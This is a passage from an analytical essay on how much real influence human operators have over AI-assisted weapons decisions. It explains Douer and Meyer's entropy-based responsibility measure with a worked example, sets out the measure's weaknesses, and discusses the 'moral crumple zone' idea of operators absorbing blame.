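Unlike a patient, however, a commander writes instructions about other people's bodies, and those people have not consented. The instructions also have to anticipate what will happen. Nobody who wrote instructions for a drone attacking a petrol station could be sure that it would clear the building next door. Command is also of little use if the commander doesn't know what the weapon will do with an order. In the F/A-18 accident, the chain of command worked as intended, but the order killed a friendly pilot.

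### Measuring the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) tried to replace words like "meaningful" with a number in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. They ask how much of what finally happens depends on the person, once one knows what the machine has contributed. Their measure uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. In its simplest form, the formula is:

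Responsibility = H(Z | X) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether an attack takes place, and X is the software's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the recommendation is known, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The operator's share is zero if the recommendation always predicts the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 100% if knowing the recommendation does not reduce the uncertainty.

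If software recommends attacking half the objects it detects, and an operator overrides its "attack" and "do not attack" recommendations equally often, H(Z) is one bit and the operator's share depends only on how often they override.

| Overrides per 100 recommendations | H(Z \| X) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2 | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 10 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 50 | 1 bit | 100% |

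As the first row shows, an operator who presses the button every time contributes nothing to the outcomes, because they would be the same without a button. That operator may still count legally as the person who decided.

The last row shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it measures how much influence the operator has but not whether that influence is any good. An operator who tosses a coin for every target overrides half the recommendations and scores 100% without exercising any judgement. The formula also averages over many decisions. An operator who refuses one recommendation in a thousand has a share of about 1%, even if that refusal saves a bus full of people. A designer could raise the score by making the software worse or by encouraging pointless refusals.

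Douer and Meyer applied the model to decisions about weapons and found that the human share was often low even when people had major tasks. If software classifies objects much better than the operator can, a sensible operator will nearly always follow it, and their share will fall even if they are neither lazy nor biased. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading. That conclusion is too sweeping if the operator has information the software lacks, such as a radio message that friendly troops have moved. The designer can then give the operator a real share by making that information easy to see and use.

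People may misjudge their share of responsibility. In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer had people classify items with help from systems of different quality. Participants' sense of responsibility generally followed the model's predictions closely, except when people who were poor at the task had a very good system. They relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was best for the result. A weapon operator who did the same would override good advice because the decision felt like theirs.

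A person can also receive more blame than their influence warrants. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. A good reason for this rule is that it prevents commanders from blaming software. But holding operators responsible does not give them more influence over the outcome, and they have little when they are working with seven seconds and a wrong symbol.
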